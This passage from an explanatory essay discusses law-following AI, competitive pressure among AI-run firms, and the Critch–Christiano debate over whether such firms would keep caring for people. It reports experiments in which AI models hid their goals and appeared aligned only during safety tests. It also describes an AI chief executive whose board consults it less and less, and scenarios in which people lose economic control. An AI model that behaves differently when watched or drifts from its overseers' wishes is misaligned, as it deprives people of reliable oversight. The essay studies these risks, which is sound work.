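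But somebody has to write the laws and choose which ones AI systems should follow. In a discussion of his earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe said he was not arguing that they should follow every law. A law-following system would also keep to a weak cap as carefully as to a strict one. It would refuse to bribe a regulator, but it could still hire lobbyists, pay for election campaigns where that is legal, or build its next factory in a country with no cap. If the firms persuaded the legislature to raise the cap from 4,000 units to 10,000, each could emit 100 units without breaking any law.

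Making the law unchangeable would prevent this, but firms could then switch to pollutants that the law did not mention, and nobody could add them. A broad ban on making Earth uninhabitable would cover new pollutants, but each firm's emissions might be too small to violate it. The law would need to limit each firm's emissions, and someone would have to lower the limits as the number of firms grew.

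Developers would also have to ensure that AI systems obey the law when they aren't being tested. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models concealed their goals during safety tests and appeared to share the developers' aims only while being tested. A system that obeyed the law only during tests would resemble Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them official power.

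Even if the design worked at first, competition could undermine it. Suppose the legal limit is 40 units and one of the hundred firms removes the constraint from its AI systems. It earns 5,000 a year while the others earn 3,200. If a profit of 5,000 lets a firm double in size each year and growth is proportional to profit, the others grow by 64% a year. The lawbreaker would become larger than all the others combined in about 23 years. If ten firms removed the constraint, their combined size would exceed that of the other 90 in about 11 years.

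The remaining firms could prevent this by refusing to supply the lawbreakers, if they noticed in time and still controlled things the lawbreakers needed. How well law-following AI works therefore depends heavily on how many firms adopt it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

### The cost of sparing people

In the discussion of Critch's production web story, Paul Christiano questioned why the firms would stop looking after people. Competition might force a firm to automate and reinvest nearly everything, but it would not determine what the firm eventually did with its wealth. A firm that served its shareholders could join the same network of trades and grow almost as fast as its rivals. Supporting people would also take only a small share of a large enough economy. After ten doublings of energy use, all the energy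 humanity uses today would be 0.1% of the total.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny, but he expected firms that ignored human values to outcompete the rest quickly in the early years. Suppose a firm has an output of 100, would double every year if it reinvested everything, and spends 20 a year supporting people. After one year it is 10% smaller than rivals that spend nothing on people, and over time the gap approaches 20%. If it waits five years before starting this spending, it never falls more than about 0.6% behind. Christiano is right that the total loss is limited, but nearly all of it comes early, so every firm has a reason to put off helping people.

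Critch described how this might happen inside a company whose AI chief executive basically serves its board. At first the board meets with the system regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to consult it less often. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch added that small departures from what people want can accumulate. If a system kept 99.99% of its regard for people at each of a million steps, it would have practically none left.

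Christiano thought a good AI chief executive would explain the danger to its board and help negotiate a way out. That is plausible if the owners are people who will suffer the damage and the AI systems serve them well. It is less likely if the firms have no human owners or pursue growth for its own sake. Critch did not think people should rely on goodwill. In a later discussion, he wrote that people would have to keep some economic or political power over the machines to avoid extinction, and he pointed to healthcare as an industry where people are still the final customers.

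Protecting the environment could require the firms to give up far more than supporting people would. After the same ten doublings, they would have to give up 92% of their energy use on Earth to keep the eventual warming from waste heat to 1 °C, compared with the 0.1% needed to support people at today's level.

The hundred-firm example shows how such costs affect a firm that acts alone. The table again assumes that firms with no restraint double every year and that growth is proportional to profit.

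| Emissions of the restrained firm | Share of profit given up | Size after ten years, compared with unrestrained rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1% | 95% |
| 60 | 16% | 43% |
| 40 | 36% | 14% |

A firm loses almost nothing by cutting its emissions slightly, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. But to keep the total within the earlier threshold of 6,000, each firm can emit at most 60 units, and a firm that kept to that limit while the others didn't would fall far behind without preventing the catastrophe.

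Moving industry into space might make it much cheaper to spare the planet. Until then, firms would have cheaper ways to keep people alive than sparing the planet. An AI system that cared only a little about people might build them cooled, sealed housing and grow their food under lamps. Even if the residents lived comfortably, they would depend on the firms for the air they breathed.
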